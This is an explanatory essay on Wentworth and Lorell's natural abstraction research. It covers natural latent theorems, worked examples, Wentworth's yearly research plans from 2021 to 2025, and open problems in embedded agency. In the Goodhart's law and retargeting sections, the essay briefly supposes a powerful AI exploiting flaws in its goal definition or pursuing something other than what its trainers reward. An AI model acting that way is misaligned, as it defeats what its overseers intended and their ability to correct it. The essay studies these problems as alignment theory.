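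The converse assumes that Bob can use any latent that satisfies mediation, even a bare record of what he saw in one place. Alice may still have concepts that aren't natural latents but translate into every model that people or AI systems actually use. The paper allows for this because it claims that its conditions are the most general only "absent further constraints".

The guarantee is also only that a translation exists, so the 2023 objection about decoding still applies. If Bob stores his record of the first card under strong encryption, the record still determines the colour, but he may never be able to work out the colour from it.

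Any latent that satisfies mediation contains at least the information in a natural latent, and a natural latent contains all the information in any latent that satisfies redundancy. This may help explain why minds converge on similar concepts. A system that has to predict through a narrow channel has reason to keep only the smallest mediator, and a system that can't rely on any single input has reason to track what is redundant.

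Wentworth and Lorell offer this as an intuition and don't prove that any learning process arrives at natural latents. A commenter on the 2023 critique had already asked for research on which abstractions a learner could find with limited data and computing time.

### Carol's coin

The paper illustrates the approximate version with a coin example. Carol has a coin whose bias Λ, the probability of landing heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times (X₁) and computes the median (Λ′), which in effect records whether at least half the flips were heads. She then flips it another 1,000 times (X₂) and computes the median of those flips too.

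The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The median is only approximately redundant, because the two batches will occasionally have different medians. A thousand flips are enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so the second batch leaves the first batch's median seriously uncertain only when the bias is in a band about 0.06 wide around one half. The uncertainty is around 1 bit inside this band and close to zero outside it, which suggests an average of about 0.06 bits. The full calculation gives 0.058.

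Wentworth and Lorell add the mediation error to twice the redundancy error and get a limit of about 0.12 bits. Someone who knows the bias can have, on average, at most this much uncertainty left about the median. By a standard inequality, that person could guess the median and be wrong at most 6% of the time.

The true uncertainty is lower still. Carol calculated the median from the first batch, so H(Λ′ | X₁) is zero, and the formula above gives an upper limit of 0.058 bits. A direct estimate gives about 0.04 bits.

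The median isn't a natural latent, though, because someone who knows only that most of the first batch landed heads can still learn a lot about the second batch by counting the heads in the first. The bias accounts for everything the batches have in common, but no finite number of flips is enough to determine its exact value.

### From stochastic to deterministic latents

Wentworth and Lorell had originally handled such cases with *stochastic* natural latents, which have a weaker redundancy condition. Someone who has seen one observable should learn almost nothing more about the latent from the other. Carol's coin meets even this condition only roughly. Her first batch gives about 4.4 bits of information about the bias, and the second adds about half a bit, as it still would if both batches were a thousand times longer.

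Stochastic latents also made translation harder to define. If Alice's latent isn't a function of the observables, agreement about the observables doesn't determine how her latent relates to Bob's. The theorems needed the extra condition that the two latents be independent given the observables. In a post presenting the 2025 paper, which shares the title *Natural Latents*, the pair called an earlier paper based on this approach "mediocre".

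A *deterministic* natural latent avoids the problem because each observable at least approximately determines it. In *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, "approximately determined" means that very little entropy remains in the latent once the observable is known. Agents that make the same predictions about the observables must then agree about how the latent relates to them. In the paper's March 2025 version, Wentworth and Lorell asked when one agent's latents could be "faithfully expressed" in terms of the other's. In the September version, they asked instead when one agent's latents were a function of the other's, and stressed in the abstract that the theorems tolerate approximation errors in the natural latent conditions.

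The stricter definition might have left out too much, because most latents in a Bayesian model aren't functions of the observables. The pair conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists too, with errors of similar size. They offered $500 for a proof in April 2025 and announced their own proof in August, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*.

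Problems then emerged with that proof. A comment described a new result about redundancy, found with the help of a language model, and expressed hope that it would provide most of what was needed to "rescue" the proof. The translation theorems don't depend on the conjecture, because they start from a deterministic latent, but they may apply to fewer cases if the conjecture is false. A post from March 2026 compares natural latents with condensation, another theory of how to organise latent variables.

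### When there is no natural latent

Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be determined with certainty from either observable alone, and the observables are independent given that quantity. If the observables are already independent, a constant meets both conditions but carries no information.

Suppose two weather stations each report rain half the time and agree 90% of the time. All four combinations of reports are possible, so only a constant can be determined with certainty from each report alone. A constant fails mediation because the reports share 0.53 bits of information. Using the first station's report as the latent satisfies mediation but not redundancy, because the second report leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the first. If the stations agreed 99.9% of the time, this uncertainty would be only 0.01 bits, and either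 report would be a good approximate natural latent.

Wentworth and Lorell expect approximate natural latents in systems where different parts share a quantity and otherwise vary independently. In a gas at equilibrium, for example, any moderately large region gives almost the same estimate of the temperature. Someone who knows the temperature can learn almost nothing about the molecules in one region from those in a distant one.

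The two observables can also be the same system at different times. If a fly is trapped in one of two closed jars, its position now and its position an hour ago both show which jar it is in, but they share almost no other information. The jar is then an approximate natural latent.

The choice of observables affects the size of the errors. Treating each of 1,000 rolls of a biased die as a separate observable gives a poor limit on the errors, because the limit grows with the number of observables. Grouping the rolls into two observables of 500 works much better, since each group gives a good estimate of the bias, while a single roll reveals very little about it.

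The theorems can't show how many everyday concepts are like the temperature of a gas rather than like the two stations that agree only 90% of the time. That is an empirical question, and much the same one as whether small summaries exist for most systems.

### What Alice and Bob must already share

The guarantee requires Alice and Bob to already make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about other observables. The theorems allow for errors in mediation and redundancy but not in this condition, as the two researchers acknowledge in a comment. Even a small disagreement can matter. Suppose Bob gives a probability of one in a thousand to an event that would take a million bits to describe, while Alice rules it out. Their predictions are nearly the same, but the event adds about 1,000 bits to Bob's uncertainty.

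Alice and Bob must also divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. In the two-particle example, the side of the line is redundant for Alice if she thinks in terms of two positions, but not for Bob if he thinks in terms of a centre of mass and a distance. Wentworth's appeal to locality would help if both agents divided the world by place and time. The paper just assumes that they can agree on a division.

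Finally, Bob's latent must account for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, but his model might not contain such a latent. When one domino knocks over another, he may think that the first fall causes the second, with no latent variable behind both. One could still build a suitable latent for him out of X₁, but it wouldn't be a concept he uses. A further problem is whether an agent much smaller than its world could meet these conditions.

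### Ontological crises, friends and ghosts

An agent that changes its theory can treat its old self as Alice and its new self as Bob. For the machine whose goal is to guard a lump of gold, "gold" is a natural latent if either of two samples shows whether the lump is gold and the samples have nothing else in common. A theory of particles that makes the same predictions about the samples, and explains what they have in common, must then contain something that determines whether the lump is gold.

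So the machine could know that its concept has a translation before it sees the new theory, whereas de Blanc's method could only look for the best match afterwards. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents in the same way, to check whether their concepts are likely to survive future theories.

But an agent usually changes its theory because the old one made a wrong prediction, and the theorem covers only observables on which the two theories agree. In de Blanc's corridor, the agent can discover the fifth square because getting from one end to the other takes one more step than expected. The two models make different predictions for the observations that would help the agent locate the new middle square, so the theorem can't be used to determine what that square corresponds to.

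Even a perfect translation does not settle what the agent should value. If the new theory distinguishes two kinds of gold that the old one treated as one, the old concept still has an exact counterpart, but the agent has to decide whether the difference matters. Demski and Garrabrant's question about what should happen to values when high-level models change therefore remains open.

In favourable cases, natural latents give a precise meaning to "correspond" in the pointers problem. If "tree" is a natural latent over two parts of a forest, an AI that meets the theorem's conditions must have something in its model that determines whether there are trees. The theorem offers no such guarantee for values like Ana's. If nothing she or the AI sees reveals whether her vanished friend is happy, the friend's happiness fails the redundancy condition. One reader saw this as the main remaining challenge,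 since people often care about things that ordinary sensors can't determine.

The concept of ghosts' happiness also fails to translate if ghosts leave no trace. By the converse theorem, some model with the same predictions contains nothing that determines how the ghosts feel. This result resembles the error report Wentworth wanted in such cases. But the theorem also applies to Ana's friend, so it can't distinguish a real person who has left no trace from a ghost who never existed.

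A ghost that does seem to leave traces causes the opposite problem. Suppose Alice hears knocking in the attic and feels the stairs tremble on exactly the same nights, and believes both happen when a ghost is unhappy. If nothing else links the two signs, the ghost's mood is a natural latent, because either sign alone reveals it. Bob makes the same predictions, but in his model the cause is an old water pump. The theorem guarantees a translation, in which "the ghost is unhappy" becomes "the pump is running".

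An AI with Bob's model could then switch off the pump and conclude that the ghost was happy. Alice would hear no more knocking and might well agree, even though she wanted a ghost to be happy and there is no ghost. Because the theorem matches variables by what they predict, it gives a translation in this case, where Wentworth had wanted an error.

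## How did the stated purpose of the research change from 2021 to 2025?

In 2019, Wentworth wanted a theory of abstraction to solve the problems of embedded agents. From 2021 to 2025, he ended each year with a post about his plans. Embedded agency is no longer an aim in the first of these, *The Plan* (2021). The table compares the posts with what he wrote in 2019 and 2020.

| Year | Problem to solve | What a solution is for | Is embedded agency an aim? |
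|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Abstraction | Solving most of the 2018 list | Yes, the main one |
| 2020 | Abstraction | Modelling embedded agents | Yes, the main one |
| 2021 | Confusion about what agents are, starting with abstraction | An AI that learns human values and acts on them | No, one passing mention |
| 2022 | Confusion about how agents work, starting with abstraction | Giving an AI a good goal that its own concepts can express | No mention |
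| 2023 | Natural abstraction, as an obstacle to many plans | Reading and redirecting AI systems, understanding embedded agents, improving philosophy | Yes, one of three |
| 2024 | Natural abstraction, and making the theory work in practice | As in 2023 | No, one passing mention |
| 2025 | The parts of natural abstraction that natural latents don't explain | As in 2023 | Only in a summary of the 2023 post |

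### Agents and human values

In 2021, Wentworth planned to clear up "fundamental confusions about agency" and then build an AI that correctly learns human values and acts on them. He thought this plan was more likely than not to work in time, and his median guess was that general AI was 10 to 15 years away.

He used "confusion" to mean that researchers didn't know which questions to ask, which approximations would hold or what they could safely ignore. For example, they couldn't say whether an *E. coli* bacterium has a model of the world, or how to tell if one agent is trying to help another whose model is completely different. Filan's AXRP interview with him the next year began with the same bacterium. Wentworth argued that trial and error couldn't replace this work, because engineers first have to know what counts as progress, and improving the range of gliders, for example, would never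 get them to the moon.

Abstraction came first because many of the questions depend on it. Finding out whether a neural network contains an agent requires deciding how to divide the network into parts, and describing human values requires saying what a tree or a car is. Wentworth planned to work next on "selection theorems", which would explain why evolution and training tend to produce certain structures, such as systems made of separate modules.

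Wentworth mentions "Embedded Agency" only once in *The Plan*, while criticising MIRI. He thought MIRI had mostly asked how to build an AI with certain properties, not how agents work in general, though he saw some improvement since "Embedded Agency" came out. His example was *tiling agents*, which make copies of themselves. MIRI had modelled them as systems that prove theorems about their successors, but Wentworth saw them as the starting point for a theory of evolution. Researchers could first describe an agent that copies itself perfectly, then add small mutations and compare the results with real organisms.

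Several of Wentworth's own questions are about embedded agents, though he doesn't use the term. One is how to find every agent in a given physical system and work out what it is optimising for. Another is how to calculate a person's goals from an atomically precise scan of their brain, body and surroundings, with unlimited computing power. The agents in these questions are physical parts of the world, but the observer does not have an embedded agent's limits. Demski and Garrabrant had asked how an agent can reason when its model has to fit inside the world it models. Wentworth was now mostly asking how an observer with a complete description of a system could recognise an agent in it. In 2019 that had been only one of his requirements for a theory of abstraction.

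### Retargeting the search

In 2022 Wentworth proposed a more direct use for the theory in *interpretability*, the study of how neural networks work inside. He had noticed that people who proposed complicated schemes for training safe AI often added that good interpretability tools would make their schemes work much better. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), he argued that with good enough tools nobody would need the schemes.

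His method, *retargeting the search*, assumes that some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, so that the AI has its own concept of something worth aiming for, such as what its user intends. It also assumes that the AI has a general-purpose search process, which can take any goal and look for ways to achieve it. The builders would find the concept and the search process, then make the concept the goal of the search.

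This would address the worry that an AI may learn to pursue something other than what its trainers reward. It wouldn't help choose the right goal, and Wentworth didn't consider it reliable enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also wanted the AI to handle changes of ontology well, because otherwise "our target may fall apart". This is a practical form of the ontological crisis on the 2018 list, in which the builders write the goal in the AI's current concepts and the AI may later replace them.

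Readers of *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* mostly attacked the second assumption. One pointed out that an AI can't compare 10^100 plans and might consider a million at most. Most of its work would then be deciding which plans to consider, so changing the goal of the final comparison may do little. Another reader cited the chess program Stockfish, whose rules of thumb for judging a position are useful only for winning. To make it get as many pawns as possible on the board at once, someone would have to develop new rules and recalculate its tables of solved endgames.

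Wentworth replied that some shortcuts work for many goals and that a system can generate them automatically. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze makes finding a path trivial, and the resulting straight-line distance is a useful guide to any destination in the maze. He also pointed out that people can take on almost any task. An office manager he knew had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, run weekly online events and written April Fools' jokes. He concluded that people must have a search process that can take new goals.

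The first reader asked what would happen to the part of the system that normally chooses the goals. Wentworth said the builders should change only the outermost search, which would still set its own subgoals. The reader accepted that a trained system could be built this way but expected real ones to be more specialised. The office manager example doesn't settle the matter, because someone who does whatever their job requires may still have the same reasons for working. Retargeting a person in Wentworth's sense would mean replacing those reasons, and nobody knows whether they are located in one place in a brain or a neural network.

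### A choice of goals

In *The Plan − 2022 Update*, Wentworth no longer thought that the first powerful AI systems had to learn human values. He thought they could aim for whichever good target their own concepts could express. The candidates included human values, doing what the user means, imitating people, and *corrigibility*, which is roughly a willingness to let people correct the system.

Wentworth had mostly ignored corrigibility because it looked to him like a "grab-bag of tricks", and because MIRI's attempts to formalise it had clashed with maximising expected utility. A conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI changed his mind. As Wentworth understood the argument, people want to be able to correct their AI systems, so any mathematical account of human values must include that wish. The hard mathematics of corrigibility would therefore be needed whether the target was corrigibility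 or human values. Wentworth still wasn't sure that corrigibility was a single natural concept, and he wanted experiments to show which targets AI systems could represent.

He said the new goal had not changed his daily research, because he needed to understand abstraction whichever target he pursued.

He had hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding natural abstractions in simulated environments by the middle of 2022, but "that basically didn't happen". His theoretical work had gone faster than expected, but applying it had gone slower. He called this a potential red flag, since it can mean that a theory is becoming disconnected from reality, but he thought the differences from his expectations were still too small to worry about much.

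### Embeddedness as one foundation among several

The change in how Wentworth treated the older problem is clearest in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022). In 2019 he had argued that the question "how does an agent model a world bigger than itself?" mostly reduces to "how does abstraction work?" He opens the 2022 post by listing both among the questions that puzzle newcomers to the field. He presents them as examples of what different researchers work on, calls the second his own, and doesn't mention a reduction. Later in the post, he lists embeddedness, abstraction and world models as separate basic concepts that need precise definitions.

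Wentworth wanted these definitions because of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. In a story he tells, a Soviet factory produced tiny, useless nails when its planners rewarded the number produced, and huge, useless ones when they rewarded the weight. A powerful AI would exploit any flaw in the definition of its goal much more aggressively. He was therefore looking for what he called "True Names", mathematical definitions that still mean what people intended when something optimises for them very hard.

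His example of a True Name is mutual information. Suppose engineers want to stop a device from leaking its internal signals by radio. Removing any correlation between the leaked signal and the internal one isn't enough. If the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the leak is its square, the correlation is zero, but an eavesdropper can still tell whether the internal signal is 0. That gives them about 0.92 of its 1.58 bits. If the mutual information between the two signals is zero, the eavesdropper learns nothing about the internal signal from the leak, no matter how they analyze it.

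In 2018, the reason for studying embeddedness was different. Demski and Garrabrant started from the fact that existing theories describe agents that are outside the world. Goodhart's law applies just as much to a Cartesian agent with a badly defined goal.

The original problem still appears in later work. In *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* (2024), Wentworth sets aside the usual picture of a Bayesian agent, which goes through a list of every possible state of the world whenever it observes something new. An agent smaller than its world can't make such a list, and his earlier idea of a "lazy" world-model was a way to do without one. The Alignment Forum's wiki page on *agent foundations*, which draws mostly on "Embedded Agency", still includes the question of how a mind can reason about a world too large to consider in full. Its suggested approaches are to study the abstractions such a mind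 would use or to develop theories of imprecise probability.

### A bottleneck for many plans

Wentworth explained in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) why his research could stay the same while its goals changed. He looks for *robust bottlenecks*, problems that block many different plans. For example, someone who wanted to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940 couldn't have known which design would work, but any design would have required quick ways to make prototypes and some means of seeing the electric fields inside them. He reasons that a problem shared by many known plans probably also blocks the plans nobody has thought of yet, including the one that will actually happen.

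Wentworth argued that abstraction is such a bottleneck for interpretability, embedded agency and "metaphilosophy", the attempt to do philosophy better. Some researchers think alignment depends on metaphilosophy because people often misjudge what they want. Wentworth guessed that 60–80% of philosophy is working out precisely what people mean by their concepts, which a theory of abstraction could help with.

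Interpretability gets the most space. Researchers often assume that one neuron, or one direction in the space of neuron activity, stands for one concept, and then find that it responds to several unrelated things. Wentworth blames the assumption and sums up his view as "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology". He compares it to describing an organism with a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions. The tree becomes enormous, and the researcher concludes that the organism is hopelessly complicated, when the problem is that decision trees are a bad way to describe it.

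Wentworth didn't expect concepts to match perfectly. Small errors do little harm as long as they stay small everywhere. If a stated goal differs from what someone really wants by at most one point for every outcome, the outcome that scores highest on the stated goal is at most two points worse than the best available. But the limits that he and Lorell had proved for natural latents apply only to the average error, so they allow large errors in rare situations, which a powerful optimiser may well seek out.

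The bottleneck argument depends on which plans could otherwise work. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth says that "not-otherwise-doomed" plans get stuck on natural abstraction, and that several popular plans that don't seem to need a theory of abstraction are doomed. These include rewarding an AI for good behaviour and fixing problems as they appear, which he expects to fail because people won't notice some of the problems. Someone who rates those plans more highly has much less reason to see abstraction as a shared obstacle.

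Independent researchers arriving at the same problem would be better evidence. In 2022 Wentworth reported that he, Christiano and Garrabrant had all come to work on roughly the same problem. He also gave a 40% chance that within two years the field would mainly be decoding the internal language of neural networks. At the end of 2024, he wrote that he had largely given up hope that the field would soon agree on its main questions and methods.

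### The self-copying bacterium

In the part of *The Plan − 2023 Version* on embedded agency, Wentworth returned to tiling agents, with a bacterium as his example. He wanted a procedure to determine whether, and where, a low-level physics simulation contains something that reliably copies itself. When a bacterium divides, the new cells don't match the old one atom for atom, so the procedure would have to determine which differences to ignore. Wentworth estimated that 80% of the problem was accurately defining what makes one thing a copy of another, which he considered a standard question about abstraction.

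He gave two more examples, the pointers problem and ontological crises. He admitted that ontological crises were "kind of a cheap shot", because the word "ontology" is in the name. He wanted natural abstractions to stay the same when the theory underneath them changes.

An experiment he describes elsewhere in the post supports his case better. Some researchers hope to find an agent by searching a physical system for a part that behaves like a simple mathematical model of one. Wentworth had tried a small version of this, looking for a simple probabilistic model in equations that describe how *E. coli* moves in response to chemicals. The results were extremely unstable because the definition left far too much open. He concluded that it lacked some constraints people rely on when they recognise an agent. One of these is probably that the variables in an agent's world-model should correspond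 to things in its surroundings. If so, researchers need to know what "correspond" means before they can recognise an embedded world-model.

In both 2019 and 2023, Wentworth argued that problems about embedded agents are largely problems about abstraction, and the experiment gives a concrete reason to believe this. But he chose different problems in 2023. Of his three examples that year, only ontological crises come from the embedded world-models cluster. The other two, copying oneself and pointing to values, are closer to robust delegation.

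The place of embedded agency in the plan also changed. Wentworth hoped for a "grand theorem" showing that certain structures inside a trained system match natural abstractions in its environment. For interpretability, the theorem would show which parts of a network to treat as concepts and what they represent. It would also make possible the tool for measuring abstractions that he had hoped for in 2021, which he called a "pragmascope". For embedded agency, it would provide a definition of "copy" and a way to test it, by checking what trained networks treat as copies. He listed self-copying agents among the problems to work on after the theorem, along with corrigibility and a theory of what words mean.

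In 2019, the project's main purpose was to help with the problem of embedded agency. By 2023, that was one of several applications, and the project would still have had two others if abstraction had turned out not to help with embedded agents.

### Putting the theory into practice

Wentworth and Lorell were already experimenting with an image generator when that post appeared, and they hoped to turn the results into a simple product. They spent three or four months on an image editor that would let users change natural latents inside the network. If these latents matched human concepts, a user could, for example, move one person's head without changing the rest of the picture.

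The project didn't work very well, and at the end of 2024 Wentworth called it a major mistake, mainly because they had learned so little from it. An earlier experiment on a small network trained on handwritten digits had gone about equally well, and he had been pleased with it because he had wanted only to move something in a natural way. In the later project he wanted to move a particular thing. Several weeks of applying natural latents to fluid flow also produced nothing notable.

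The product served the existing purpose. Wentworth wanted paying users because they would quickly show him where the theory was wrong. He chose images over text because he wanted to know about physical things like trees and people, which are more simply related to pixels than to words. A reader objected that text reflects the structure of the world too, so findings about how networks learn should mostly carry over. Wentworth replied that he wasn't very interested in the networks themselves. He wanted to know which patterns in the environment they had learned, and he thought interpretability researchers had to understand those patterns first.

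By then he put the chance of a good outcome below 50%, and he and Lorell assumed they would have to do more of the work themselves.

### Starting from the territory or from the mind

The plan hardly changed in 2025, but natural latents were no longer the main focus. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth describes two ways to make further progress.

The *territory-first* approach looks for properties of physical systems that make certain abstractions suit them. The standard example is again the gas in a box. Natural latents came out of this approach, but Wentworth lists several things they don't explain:

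- They show what information has to travel between parts of a system but say much less about how to represent it.
- They might pick out the variables in a gas law or a circuit law but not the law that connects them.
- They don't provide a way to go back from a summary to a realistic example of the small-scale details.

He also wanted to know why nearly all technical diagrams, from electronic circuits to charts of dependencies, consist of boxes joined by lines.

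One reader thought the answer to the last question was that the people who draw causal diagrams can't follow many causes at once. Nobody draws a diagram of why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C, because it would need a vast number of arrows, so textbooks report the measurement instead. Another reader thought a rougher explanation might be possible, perhaps of why methanol's freezing point isn't −108°C.

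This dispute is about the role of the agent's size. In 2019, Wentworth argued that a small agent has to leave things out. The territory-first approach barely needs that argument, because the collisions in a gas destroy the details for every observer without perfect information, even a superintelligence. If the first reader is right, some abstractions exist only because the minds that use them are small, and studying gases won't explain those abstractions.

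In the *mind-first* approach, researchers would train several kinds of network on images or video of the physical world and look for structures that appear in all of them. The aim is to find laws for how patterns in the data shape a network, then use those laws to identify natural abstractions from the network. Ideally this would work even if nobody knew beforehand what a natural abstraction looks like. The approach is closely related to interpretability, but Wentworth would use the network to study the world outside it.

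He thought that singular learning theory, a mathematical account of which solutions a learning system favours, gives the right general picture. A reader doubted this because the basic theory describes a learner that compares every possible setting of the network, while real networks change a little at a time. If a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all of them are in place, ordinary training might need roughly e^(1000c) steps to find it, where c is a constant. If the network can learn the solution in useful pieces of at most 50 parts, it might need only about e^(50c). The reader hadn't worked this out rigorously, but if it is roughly right, two systems in the same environment could learn different abstractions because their training could reach different ones.

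Another reader thought Wentworth was generalising from too few examples. In this reader's view, natural latents lump together things that differ in important ways, such as a particular tree and the concept "tree". The reader thought a better theory would start with detailed studies of individual words. Wentworth wrote that one could reasonably call natural latents the "only rigorous foothold" on the core problem so far, but he didn't yet know what the next foothold would be.

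### New aims and new readers

Some of these changes reflect Wentworth's readers more than his aims. In 2019 and 2020 he was writing largely for people who already knew the 2018 list. By 2022 he was also training newcomers to alignment research, hoping to interest scientists who study complex systems, and expecting interpretability researchers to adopt his view of their subject. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* he says he chose different routes to abstraction because they would appeal to "very different readers". This is probably why embedded agency reappears there after he had hardly mentioned it for two years. He was showing people who cared about embedded agency why they should also care about abstraction, while presenting the same work to interpretability researchers as a solution to their own problems.

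The move away from human values in 2022 changed the research's aim, since the plan could now succeed with an AI that accepted correction even if nobody had worked out what people value. The earlier move away from embedded agency was partly a change of vocabulary, because Wentworth kept asking how to find agents in physical systems. It also changed his plans. In 2019 he intended to develop a theory of ordinary maps and then extend it to maps that are part of their own territory, but none of the next steps he listed in 2025 is about such maps.

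## Which of the 2018 world-model problems did the abstraction work leave open?

In 2019, Wentworth thought a theory of abstraction would directly address four of the seven embedded world-models problems: realizability, high-level models, multi-level models and ontological crises. The table shows how far the work had got on each of the seven by the end of 2025. "Result" means a theorem answers part of the original question, and "reformulation" means there is a more precise question but no answer yet. "Nothing" means the main theorems and Wentworth's yearly plans contain neither.

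| Problem | Outcome | What the abstraction work offers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realizability | Reformulation | A small agent may have a true coarse hypothesis even if it can't store a complete one | How to learn when every coarse hypothesis is false |
| Logical uncertainty | Nothing | A hope that logical induction can replace ordinary probability later | A theory for agents with limited time to calculate |
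| High-level models | Partial result | An exact test for variables that capture what two parts of the world share | The laws that connect these variables, and a way for a small agent to find them |
| Multi-level models | Reformulation | Definitions of when a simple causal model matches a detailed one | When to switch levels, and which model to revise if they conflict |
| Ontological crises | Partial result | A guaranteed translation between theories that make the same predictions | Crises that begin with a wrong prediction |
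| Naturalized induction | Nothing | A requirement that the agent recognise itself in its model | A method for doing so |
| Anthropic reasoning | Nothing | A suggestion that copies should decide as one agent | Probabilities for how many copies exist |

### High-level models, multi-level models and ontological crises

The strongest result concerns high-level models and bears on the 2018 hope that people could understand the parts of a machine's world-model. Suppose a variable in an AI's model is a natural latent over two observables, and people make the same predictions as the AI about both. Then any human model that explains what the observables have in common also determines the AI's variable.

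The theorem does more than reformulate the question, because it states exact conditions, but nobody knows how many everyday concepts meet them. Wentworth and Lorell also leave it to the agents to work out which words refer to natural latents, and over which parts of the world. The result is partial because it covers variables but not the laws that a model also needs.

The work on causal abstraction defines when a simple model agrees with a detailed one, but the 2018 question about multi-level models is mostly what to do when they disagree, or when the detailed model is too slow to use all the time. Suppose a coarse weather forecast is wrong 5% of the time, and an accurate one costs $100 to run. Running the accurate forecast is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than $2,000. The definitions of causal abstraction don't include the cost of using a model, so they can't determine when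 to switch to the detailed one. They can show that two models disagree, but not which one is wrong.

Ontological crises are harder to judge. The translation theorem mostly covers the easier kind, in which a new theory explains the same observations with different parts. In the harder kind, the high-level models themselves change. Someone who stops believing in witches, for example, also changes their predictions about what a curse will do, so the theorem doesn't apply.

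### Logical uncertainty, naturalized induction and anthropic reasoning

The theorems measure uncertainty by entropy, which ignores how hard something is to calculate. For example, suppose someone picks three primes at random, p with 300 digits and q and r with 400 digits each, and writes p × q on one card and p × r on another. Then p is an exact natural latent, because it is the smaller prime factor of the number on either card and the cards have nothing else in common.

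But someone with only one card and an ordinary computer has no known way to find p in a reasonable time. Someone with both cards could find it almost at once by calculating the largest number that divides both numbers. Under the theorems, these two people are equally well informed about p. An embedded agent has to account for the difference, so Wentworth's decision to postpone logical uncertainty affects even his best results.

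The theorems leave naturalized induction open. Caspar Oesterheld, whom MIRI's text cites, describes the problem as a type mismatch between "mental stuff" and "physics stuff". Two people looking at the same tree receive different patterns of light. Each has to connect those patterns to objects in a common world before they can treat the tree's trunk and branches as shared observables. The theorems assume this connection because they start with the shared observables.

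Demski and Garrabrant also think it may be strange for every hypothesis to describe a world as if from outside, when the agent only ever sees it from inside. They use the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase "views from nowhere" for such descriptions. The natural latent theorems describe a world from outside too.

Of the 2018 problems, anthropic reasoning gets the least attention in the abstraction work. Wentworth's 2020 argument about two copies of a program concerns how the copies should choose, not how likely it is that there are two. If a coin flip decided the number of copies, grouping a thousand copies into one agent wouldn't help a program work out whether the coin landed heads.

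### Agents too small for the theorems

On MIRI's account, an agent bigger than its world can hold an exact model of it, think through every course of action, and keep track of every way the world might be. An embedded agent can't do any of these, at least not straightforwardly. But the natural latent theorems assume that their two agents, Alice and Bob, already agree exactly about the observables, and Wentworth and Lorell put no limit on the agents' memory or computing power.

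Realizability would help justify the assumption. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) cites a classic theorem that a Bayesian's predictions approach the true probabilities if its prior gives the true world a positive probability. Two Bayesians who meet this condition and see the same evidence will therefore come to agree, but two who don't meet it may not. Suppose Alice thinks a coin lands heads either 75% or 25% of the time, Bob thinks it lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and the coin is actually fair. They could watch it forever and never settle on the same prediction.

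The best reply is that small agents like Alice and Bob need to agree only about the two observables, not the whole world, and the variable that connects the observables may be tiny. For example, both can store a gas's temperature even though neither can track its molecules. Limited bandwidth also gives each a reason to keep the smallest adequate summary, and the theorems tolerate some error in that summary.

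This reply works well when the smallest summary fits inside the agent. Suppose two letters report the same ten yes-or-no answers, each equally likely to be yes or no, and have nothing else in common. Alice's natural latent is the set of ten answers, but Bob has room for only four, so he treats the other six as unrelated between the letters. After reading one letter, he can't predict those six answers in the other, so his predictions are 6 bits worse than Alice's on average.

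A rule from the paper's appendix seems to extend the theorem to Bob. If a latent satisfies mediation exactly in his model, and his predictions are at most ε bits worse than Alice's, then the latent satisfies mediation under her probabilities with an error of at most ε. Here ε is 6, so Bob's latent should leave at most 6 bits of uncertainty about the ten answers, and it leaves exactly 6. This makes the requirement of perfect agreement less strict than it looks, but only under Alice's probabilities. Under Bob's probabilities, a rare event that Alice rules out could still add a lot of uncertainty.

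But the guarantee is now weak, because Bob is missing more than half of what Alice knows. Limited bandwidth also doesn't make small agents converge in this case. If Dana has room for four answers too, she may keep a different four, and then her summary will share no information with Bob's. Which answers each keeps will probably depend on what they want to do. An agent much smaller than its world will often be in Bob's position, with too little room even for the best summary.

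### Two ideal reasoners in a bar

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* avoids the problem of small agents by applying natural latents to an ideal reasoner. A Solomonoff inductor predicts as AIXI does, by giving more weight to shorter programs. The story's two characters, a customer in a foreign bar and the bartender, are both Solomonoff inductors. The customer points to an unfamiliar drink and asks for one. The bartender points to a picture on the menu to check, then serves a drink that matches the customer's expectations. The puzzle is why these two examples are enough, since the bartender could have been sorting drinks by alcohol content and the customer by colour.

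The post measures information by the length of programs. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x from y. Each drink is a string of bits xᵢ, which a fixed machine can rebuild from a shared recipe Λ and a string φᵢ containing the details of that particular drink. The recipe is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: the recipe and all the details together are within ε bits of the shortest such description of all the drinks.
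- *Redundancy*: for each drink alone, the recipe and some string of details are within ε′ bits of the shortest such description of that drink.

A recipe that lists every drink in full satisfies mediation but is a wasteful way to describe just one. An empty recipe satisfies redundancy, but the details of each drink then have to repeat whatever the drinks have in common. If the customer's recipe Λ and the bartender's recipe Λ′ both meet the two conditions, then

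K(Λ | Λ′) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x)),

where K(x) is the complexity of all the drinks together, and the same limit holds for K(Λ′ | Λ). A short program can therefore turn either recipe into the other. If the drinks take a million bits to describe, the logarithm is about 20, so the theorem is informative only for recipes much longer than that.

With several kinds of drink, the customer and bartender first have to sort the drinks by kind. For example, drinks 1, 2, 5 and 7 might share one recipe, drinks 3 and 4 another, and drinks 6 and 8 a third, with nothing in common between groups. Any such grouping is unique, because two drinks that share information have to be in the same group. Both inductors will find it if they look for it.

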